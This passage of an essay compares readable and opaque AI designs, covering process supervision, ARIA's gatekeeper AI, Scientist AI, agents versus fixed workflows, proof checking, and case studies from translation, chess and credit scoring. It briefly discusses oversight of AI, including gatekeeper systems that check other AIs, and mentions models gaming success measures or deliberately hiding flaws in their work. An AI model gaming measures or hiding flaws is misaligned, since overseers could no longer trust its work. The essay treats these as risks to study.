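None of these penalties is close to the 100-fold or greater increase for weight-sparse transformers. But they could grow if internal vectors start to outperform text in large models. The small experiments on GPT-2 can't show whether that will happen.

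### Proposals that require more structure

A model's ordinary written reasoning can take any form, and its answer may not depend on that reasoning. Some researchers want to build systems whose answers do depend on it.

In 2022, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research organisation Ought argued for supervising a system's process instead of its outcomes. They defined process-based systems as ones built from subtasks that people can understand, with direct supervision of each step. Outcome-based systems are trained end to end on final results. Stuhlmüller and Byun argued that process-based systems are more useful for work such as long-range forecasting and policy decisions, where developers have few outcomes to train on. They also expected that, in the long term, these systems would be less likely to game a measure of success. A reader of their post objected that people have limited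 time for supervision and might do better to spend it on specifying the desired outcome.

Of these proposals, Ought's has the best measurements. Ought, which built the research assistant Elicit, developed a method for finding and improving the weakest step in a chain of model calls. In *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues used this method to answer questions about scientific papers. Accuracy rose from 25% to 65% at describing the placebo in a medical trial, and from 38% to 69% on questions about language-processing papers. The baselines used fewer steps and models weaker than today's, so these gains don't show that the method would help current models.

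Process supervision can also make the steps more reliable, with little effect on how many answers are correct. *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared it with training on outcomes, which gave about as many correct answers and needed less labelling. But correct reasoning required feedback on the steps, or a learned reward that imitated it. Among solutions with correct answers, the paper's best methods cut the share with faulty reasoning from 14.0%, the previous best result, to 3.4%.

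In *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), the AI company Conjecture took a similar approach to general AI. It proposed building "predictably boundable systems", whose abilities people can limit and forecast, instead of powerful end-to-end ones. Conjecture withheld most technical details. It later described building AI "by component, using LLMs sparingly", but doesn't seem to have published a comparison with an end-to-end system.

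Drexler's 2023 open agency model divides the work among separate AI systems. Some propose plans, others criticise them, people choose between the plans, and further systems carry out limited tasks. People can read the plans and criticisms even if each system is opaque. The model is a way to organise AI systems more than a design for one, so it has no benchmark score. Teams of language-model agents now work partly this way, though often without a person choosing between plans.

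Safeguarded AI relies on checking rather than readable reasoning. David Dalrymple designed the programme for ARIA, a UK government research funder. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes a "gatekeeper" AI that keeps other AI systems within agreed limits for a particular use, such as balancing an electricity grid. The gatekeeper resembles the checker in a car, but it was meant to prove mathematically that a proposed action is safe according to an explicit model of the world.

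ARIA has since dropped the programme's planned investment in specialised AI systems. Its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that frontier models had improved faster than expected, so ARIA redirected the effort to a broader set of mathematical tools for the next generation of AI. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* now emphasises cybersecurity as the place to demonstrate these tools. The change suggests that ARIA expected specialised systems to have trouble keeping up with general ones and thought it more useful to check the general systems' work.

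*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system designed to understand the world without acting in it or having goals of its own. One part would propose theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with explicit probabilities. People could inspect the theories and use the system to estimate whether another AI's proposed action would cause harm. The paper is a research plan and reports no trained system, so it provides no evidence about whether this design reduces capability.

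### Fixed workflows and trained agents

Software repair offers a more direct test of whether structure reduces performance. *Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024) presents a fixed workflow of language-model calls that locates the relevant files and lines, writes many candidate patches, and uses tests to choose one. An engineer can read everything each step passes to the next, as in a driving pipeline. An agent instead receives a few tools, such as a command line and a file editor, and chooses each action itself.

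The two approaches scored about the same in late 2024. Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the Agentless workflow fixed 50.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, and Anthropic's own agent fixed 49%. The comparison somewhat favours Agentless, because it chose among many patches while the agent made one attempt. However, some of the agent's successful runs took hundreds of turns and over 100,000 tokens.

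*Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on the separate skills that a workflow needs, such as locating a fault and writing a test. The model scored 60.4% in a workflow that, here too, could choose among many patches. After further training on 5,000 recorded agent runs, it scored 48.6% as an agent on a single attempt. The team also found that training on workflow skills made the model easier to turn into an agent, much as human-chosen labels help to train end-to-end driving systems.

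Agents improved quickly after that. In September 2025, Anthropic reported 77.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with just a command line and a file editor. Most of that gain may come from a better model, and nobody seems to have given a fixed workflow the same amount of training. Still, the result shows that an agent no longer needs a human-designed sequence of steps to do well on this task.

One clear structural advantage of agents is that they can return to earlier steps. Suppose the first stage of a workflow finds the right file for 75% of issues. Later stages can't fix the other 25%. An agent that sees its patch fail can search again, and if it then finds the right file for half of the remaining issues, it can fix up to 87.5% of the total. Engineers can add return paths to a workflow, but each one makes the sequence less predictable and harder to test.

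A trained agent is less opaque than PilotNet because people can still read its commands and written reasoning. But engineers lose the fixed boundary between steps. They can measure how often a workflow's first stage finds the right file, but an agent has no fixed first stage because it may search, edit and test in any order.

### Readable processes and checkable products

For some tasks, people can verify the answer without understanding how the system found it. Anyone can check with one multiplication that 8,051 = 83 × 97, even if an unreadable network found the factors.

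Mathematical proofs are the most important example. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write a proof in complete detail. A small program called the *kernel* checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. If the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem holds as stated, even if the search that found the proof involved thousands of agents reasoning in vectors. AI systems produced Lean proofs of major new results in 2026, and mathematicians can rely on these proofs without reading the systems' reasoning.

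People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. A theorem that a car always stops in time is of little use if it assumes that the car's perception system never misses a pedestrian. A valid proof may also be too long or strange to help anyone understand why the theorem is true.

Requiring machine-checkable proofs doesn't necessarily reduce capability much. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems in ordinary language. A system from Harmonic also solved five, with machine-checkable proofs in Lean. The companies didn't publish comparable computation figures, so the Lean proofs may have taken much more computation. A proof checker can also help in training, because it provides a reliable reward without human graders.

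This approach works when people can state precisely what counts as a correct answer and checking is much easier than finding one.

| Task | What software can check | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical theorem | Every step of a formal proof | Whether the formal statement is the intended one |
| Software with a formal specification | That the program meets the specification on all allowed inputs | Whether the specification covers everything important |
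| Timetable or delivery route | That it breaks no stated limits | Whether the limits are complete, and often whether a better plan exists |
| Ordinary software repair | That the program passes the available tests | Behaviour that the tests don't cover |
| Long-range forecast or policy advice | Calculations and the existence of cited sources | Most of the reasoning |

The last row contains the tasks Ought had in mind. Forecasts may take decades to resolve, and nobody can observe what would have happened under a different policy. People can't rely on checking the results of these tasks, so they need to be able to read the reasoning. Any capability lost by keeping it readable therefore matters most for these tasks.

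## What makes developers keep or drop transparent designs?

Developers of translation systems, chess engines and credit scores had to choose between readable and opaque designs years before most developers of general AI did. They dropped readable designs where opaque ones performed much better and mistakes did little harm. They kept readable designs where the performance gap was small, where a readable step made training easier, or where the law required a reason for each decision. As of late 2026, none of the main laws and commitments on general AI directly rewards a readable architecture.

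### Text translation dropped its readable tables

Until about 2016, most machine translation was *phrase-based*. These systems store a table of short phrases, with possible translations and a probability for each translation. They split a sentence into phrases, look them up, and pick the combination of translations with the best total score, which includes a score for fluency. If a system translated the German word "Bank" as "bench" in a sentence about loans, an engineer could find the table entry and see which score led to that choice. A neural system turns the sentence into learned numbers and generates the translation from those, so an engineer has no entry to look up.

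The first neural systems were already better than phrase-based ones. Durrani, Dalvi and colleagues built both kinds for the same contest, as described in *QCRI Machine Translation Systems for IWSLT 16* (2017). Their phrase-based system was very strong and had neural components, but a group of eight neural models beat it from Arabic to English by 2 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations, and by less in the other direction. At the main annual translation contest in 2016, neural systems clearly won 8 of the 9 language directions they entered, according to *Fine-grained human evaluation of neural versus phrase-based machine translation* (2017). In that paper's evaluation, human annotators found 54% fewer errors in a neural system's output than in the output of the weaker of two phrase-based systems.

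*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reported about 60% fewer errors than Google's phrase-based production system on several popular language pairs. *Is Neural Machine Translation Ready for Deployment?* (Junczys-Dowmunt, Dwojak and Hoang, 2016) compared the two approaches across 30 language directions and showed that neural translation was also fast enough for commercial use.

Readable tables made individual errors easier to trace, but this was a small benefit when the neural system made less than half as many errors.

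### Speech translation mostly kept its transcript

Some speech translation systems use a *cascade*, in which one network transcribes the speech and another translates the transcript. Both networks are opaque, but people can read the transcript to check which one made a mistake. A *direct* system goes from sound to translated text without a transcript.

Cascades have done unusually well for a readable design. Every entry in the 2024 offline contest at IWSLT, the field's main annual workshop, was a cascade, according to *End-to-end Automatic Speech Recognition and Speech Translation* (2025). Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues report in *The Effectiveness of Speech Modality Integration into LLMs* (2025) that cascades also came out ahead at IWSLT 2025. They tested 12 cascades, 4 direct systems and 5 language models that accept speech on 16 benchmarks. Cascades were the most reliable overall,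 and only one speech model, Voxtral, regularly matched or beat the best of them. All the models had fewer than 32 billion parameters, so larger speech models might do better.

Developers seem to keep transparent designs mainly because of data. *MLLP-VRAIN UPV system for the IWSLT 2025 Simultaneous Speech Translation Translation task* (2025) notes that transcribed recordings and translated texts are plentiful, but recordings paired with translations are scarce and expensive. A cascade can learn transcription and translation separately, using the plentiful data for each. The transcript also gives engineers a place to intervene. Iranzo-Sánchez, Mas-Mollà and colleagues (2026) used a cascade again in an entry for IWSLT 2026 and made its speech recogniser favour words they expected to hear.

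Like other readable interfaces, the transcript loses information, in this case tone of voice and emotion. Its errors also carry over into the translation. *NaijaS2ST* (2026) attributes the poor results of cascades on Nigerian languages to such errors; direct systems and speech models did consistently better. When the output is also speech, the ranking depends on the measure. In *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models* (2026), an end-to-end model produced the best text translations into English, but a cascade led when the benchmark scored transcripts of the spoken output. For speech in other languages, the end-to-end systems sounded much more natural.

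Developers therefore kept this readable step mostly because it improved results. If recordings with translations become plentiful, or speech models need fewer of them, that reason will disappear.

### Chess kept the search and replaced the judgement

A chess engine such as Stockfish looks ahead through possible moves and replies, scores each resulting position, and chooses the move that leads to the best score it can force. Until 2020, experts wrote Stockfish's scoring formula by hand from chess concepts. The project then added a small neural network that scores positions from basic inputs. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that the developers trained the network on millions of positions that the engine had scored by searching ahead.

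The network made the engine more than 80 Elo points stronger in early tests. Elo is a rating scale on which a lead of *D* points gives an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)) per game, counting a draw as half. A lead of 80 points gives an expected score of 61%. Stockfish 12, the first full release with the network, was about 130 points stronger than its predecessor, according to *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*. That lead gives an expected score of 68%.

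At first, users could choose either scoring method. *SF wiki exploration* reports that by August 2023 the hand-written formula was about 250 points weaker than the network (an expected score of 19% against it), and the developers deleted it. The gap had grown because the network kept improving. A developer who compares a mature readable design with the first version of an opaque one may therefore underestimate the eventual gap.

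Stockfish kept its explicit search, so anyone can still read the line of moves it expects and play through it, but they can't see why its network rates the final position above the alternatives. Some driving companies made a similar compromise by putting learned planners inside explicit rules. The compromise works especially well in chess because the rules of the game describe exactly what each move does, while there are no comparable rules for predicting what a pedestrian will do.

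### Rudin's case for readable models

Credit scoring, by contrast, has kept a transparent design. Lenders settled on logistic regression by the 1990s, and opaque models still haven't displaced it in regulated retail lending, according to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026). Logistic regression adds up weighted facts about the applicant, such as income and missed payments, and converts the total into a probability of default. Doctors use hundreds of similar point systems to estimate medical risks.

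Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, wrote the best-known defence of interpretable models, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her claim is strongest for tabular data with meaningful variables, where she says simple and complex models often perform about equally well after careful data preparation.

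One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. It uses over 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, three rules using only age, sex and number of past offences were about as accurate. The first rule predicts an arrest within two years for any man aged 18 to 20. The longer form is also more likely to contain mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of containing at least one error.

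Rudin also argues that readability can improve accuracy. In a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on fixed data. The team gained much more by reading its models, noticing false assumptions and errors in the data, and correcting them. Benchmarks with fixed datasets can't measure that benefit.

### What newer benchmarks show

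Rudin's claim has held up fairly well against the opaque models of 2018, but less well against newer ones. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) compares many methods on four collections of classification tasks. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Method | What people can read | CC-18 | TabArena-Lite | TALENT | BeyondArena |
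|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2, a pretrained network | Nothing | 87.2 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 83.9 |
| TICL³, the team's own method | The final weighted sum | 85.6 | 87.7 | 81.7 | 83.3 |
| CatBoost, many combined decision trees | Very little | 84.9 | 86.6 | 79.9 | 82.4 |
| Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) | The contribution of each fact | 84.0 | 86.5 | 77.9 | 82.5 |
| Logistic regression | Everything | 76.4 | 80.6 | 73.8 | 78.0 |

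The EBM learns a separate curve for each fact and adds the results. It is within 2 points of CatBoost on every collection and slightly ahead on one. But it trails TabICLv2, which had already learned from many other tables, by 1.4 to 5.1 points. Logistic regression trails by 6 to 11. The team limited training to 1,600 rows per dataset, so the gaps could differ for a bank with millions of customers.

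The EBM looks worse on a public leaderboard that *TabAbax* (2026) reports as of October 2026. The best pretrained network has an Elo rating of 1,957, compared with 1,411 for LightGBM (another tree method) and 1,254 for the EBM. The top network would beat the EBM on 98% of datasets under the Elo formula used in chess. But Elo mostly measures how often a method wins, not by how much, and the margin may be too small to matter to a lender.

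Newer methods recover much of the difference by making only the last step readable. TICL³ uses TabICLv2 to find past cases that resemble the new one, then fits a weighted sum to those cases. It comes within 0.3 to 1.6 points of TabICLv2. People can see how much each fact added to the score, but not why the network picked those cases. Steerling has a similar limit, because its concepts explain only its last layer.

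*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes a related method, KernelICL, which takes a weighted average of the outcomes of past cases and makes the weights visible. Its developers reported that it performed within 0.2% of the opaque original on 55 datasets. In the tests by Eisenberg and colleagues, it trailed the newer TabICLv2 by 0.5 to 4.6 points.

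Readable models can also take longer to build. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 of them on 216 datasets and found that methods designed to keep a model small took much longer to train, which they call an "interpretability tax". The longer training is probably a minor expense for most lenders.

### Why lenders put up with weaker models

In credit scoring, opaque models have a clear but modest lead. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* summarises a 2015 comparison of 41 methods, which found that combined models gained 3 to 5 points of AUC. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random customer who repays. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) found that the pretrained network TabPFN-3 beat logistic regression on all 14 of its credit-default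 datasets.

US law gives lenders a reason to accept that gap. The federal rule Regulation B requires lenders that refuse credit to disclose their main reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Circular 2022-03* (2022) quotes the rule that these reasons must be specific and that failing to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. With a scorecard, a lender can read off which facts lost the applicant the most points. The circular also rules out a complex algorithm as an excuse for missing reasons, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Circular 2022-03* (2022).

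The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025, but the duty comes from the regulation, which remains in force. The changes to Regulation B that took effect in July 2026 narrow other protections, and the summary in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) doesn't list the statement of reasons among the protections narrowed.

The rule doesn't require a readable model. A lender could use an opaque one and calculate reasons afterwards, but those reasons might not match what the model did. The law makes readable models easier to defend, which was apparently enough to keep them in use where they were already standard and opaque models performed only modestly better. But lenders had used scorecards for decades, so habit and the cost of switching may be part of the reason they kept them.

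### What separates the cases

| Field | Lead of the opaque design | Natural readable step | Who pays for mistakes | Duty to give reasons | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text translation | 54–60% fewer errors | None that describes language well | Mostly users | No | Opaque design replaced the readable one |
| Speech translation | Usually none | A transcript | Mostly users | No | Cascades still lead in many settings |
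| Chess | 80 Elo points, later 250 | Moves and replies | Almost nobody | No | Network inside an explicit search |
| Retail credit | 3–5 AUC points | Income, debts, missed payments | Lender and applicant | Yes, in the US | Scorecards persist |

Performance is enough to explain the first three outcomes, without considering law or liability. Text and speech translation have similar users and similar consequences of failure. But speech translation could use transcripts, which people already write for other purposes, while text translation had no readable description of meaning that worked as well as learned numbers. This is discouraging for transparent designs in general AI. Written reasoning has helped performance, as transcripts have, but there is no agreed list of concepts for the rest of what a model does.

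COMPAS shows that a small accuracy gap isn't enough to make developers choose a transparent design. Courts kept using it although three free rules predicted reoffending about as well. Rudin attributes COMPAS's opacity to secrecy rather than complexity. She argues that a company can charge for a secret formula but hardly for three published rules, and that the company doesn't pay when a mistaken score keeps someone in prison. A developer's choice therefore depends on which losses the developer bears, as well as on how large they are.

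### A simple adoption test

A developer that wants to maximise profit should choose the transparent design when

*sH* + *D* + *A* > *V*

*H* is the harm the design prevents in a year, and *s* is the share of that harm the developer would have paid for. *D* is the yearly saving on debugging, *A* is the yearly saving on approval, and *V* is the profit lost because the system is less capable or arrives later. The amounts below are invented for illustration.

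| Per year | Robotaxi operator | General AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented (*H*) | $30 million | $1,000 million |
| Share the developer pays (*s*) | 100% | 10% |
| Saving on failures (*sH*) | $30 million | $100 million |
| Saving on debugging (*D*) | $15 million | $200 million |
| Saving on approval (*A*) | $10 million | $50 million |
| Total savings | $55 million | $350 million |
| Value of capability lost (*V*) | $26 million | $2,000 million |
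| Better choice | Transparent | Opaque |

The robotaxi operator sells 500,000 rides a week at $20 each, or $520 million a year. A readable interface with an independent checker prevents ten serious crashes a year at $2 million each, which saves $20 million. It also lowers the yearly chance of a $500 million suspension from 5% to 3%, which is worth another $10 million a year. But the cars drive more cautiously, which costs the operator 5% of its fares, or $26 million. Overall, the transparent design leaves the operator $4 million a year better off.

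That result depends on how much crash harm the readable design prevents. If it prevents none, savings fall to $25 million and the opaque design comes out slightly ahead. Nobody has measured how much readable structure reduces crashes on real roads, so an operator could reasonably choose either design.

Suppose the general AI developer, which has a gross profit of $20 billion, releases its transparent model four months late, the delay estimated earlier for a 3% loss gap. If customers move to rivals and its gross profit falls by 10%, it loses $2 billion. The savings would offset only a 1.75% drop in gross profit, or $350 million. Even if the developer had to pay for all the harm its models cause, the savings would rise only to $1.25 billion.

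The two developers differ mainly in how much a small delay hurts them. A robotaxi rider can't easily tell which of two cars has the better planner, but a business customer can switch to a better model by changing a few lines of code.

### What rewards transparency in general AI

The EU's AI Act comes closest to legally requiring transparent designs. It requires high-risk systems, such as those for credit scoring or recruitment, to be transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret the output. Billa and colleagues expect such rules to increase demand for readable models. But a developer may be able to comply with good documentation and explanations calculated afterwards. Rudin made the same point about the EU's earlier data protection law, arguing that it calls for an explanation but doesn't make clear whether the explanation has to be accurate.

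An amendment in force since July 2026 also postponed the duties to December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

US commitments on managing AI risk are voluntary, and companies can meet them with any architecture. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. The commitments might still favour readable systems a little if auditors can examine such systems faster, or if the standards require companies to explain serious failures.

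Developers can fall a few months behind the best models and still have some buyers. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka puts the best model with downloadable weights about three months behind the best closed ones, and the best American one about six months behind. Organisations use such models because they are cheap or can be run on the organisation's own computers. The four-month delay in the example is within the range that some buyers already accept, but the delays estimated earlier for a 10% loss gap or a weight-sparse model fall outside it.

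Buyers of models with downloadable weights accept less capability in return for a lower price and more control. This doesn't show demand for transparency, because these models are as hard to understand as closed ones. A transparent model would probably have to offer the same benefits, or sell mainly to banks, hospitals and others that have to justify their decisions.

All three incentives reward outcomes, documents or procedures, so they favor a readable architecture only if it is the cheapest way to provide these.

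### How regulation or an accident could change the balance

A rule that applies to every competitor changes the adoption test far more than liability does. The general AI developer in the example loses $2 billion mostly because customers can switch to a rival with a better model. If every rival has to accept the same four-month delay, customers can't get a better model elsewhere. If the loss then fell to 1% of gross profit, or $200 million, the same $350 million of savings would cover it without any change in the technology.

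Rudin proposed barring companies from using an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable one exists. A weaker version would only require companies to report how accurate the readable alternatives are.

A serious accident could create political support for requiring AI systems to be explainable. Cruise lost its permits to operate cars without drivers after one crash in San Francisco and a dispute over what it had disclosed. If an AI system caused a disaster and its developer couldn't explain why, regulators might demand explanations before allowing similar systems back into use. Insurers could act sooner by charging more to cover systems whose failures nobody can explain.

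### Why competition may prevent it

The binding rule has to cover every serious rival, including those abroad. A country that acts alone slows its own developers, and the EU postponed even a fairly mild duty. Governments can also reverse guidance quickly, as the CFPB did. Lawmakers may prefer to regulate outcomes, as the UN driving rules largely do, and companies can then keep opaque designs that pass the tests.

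An even bigger obstacle is that the more capable system may also be the safer one. Phrase-based translation was easier to inspect than neural translation but made over twice as many errors. If a readable AI system gives more wrong medical advice than an opaque one, *H* is negative, and stricter liability pushes developers away from transparency. The readable system is safer when the danger is a rare failure that ordinary testing misses, such as a model deliberately hiding a flaw in its work. Such failures worry AI safety researchers most, but they have little effect on a company's finances until one causes serious harm.

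Competition seems likely to outweigh regulation for now. Rudin's stronger rule would not affect frontier language models, because nobody has built a readable model that performs as well. The reporting rule would be more useful, because it would require developers to train and test a readable version at a modest size and publish how far it falls short. This would cost little compared with a frontier training run.
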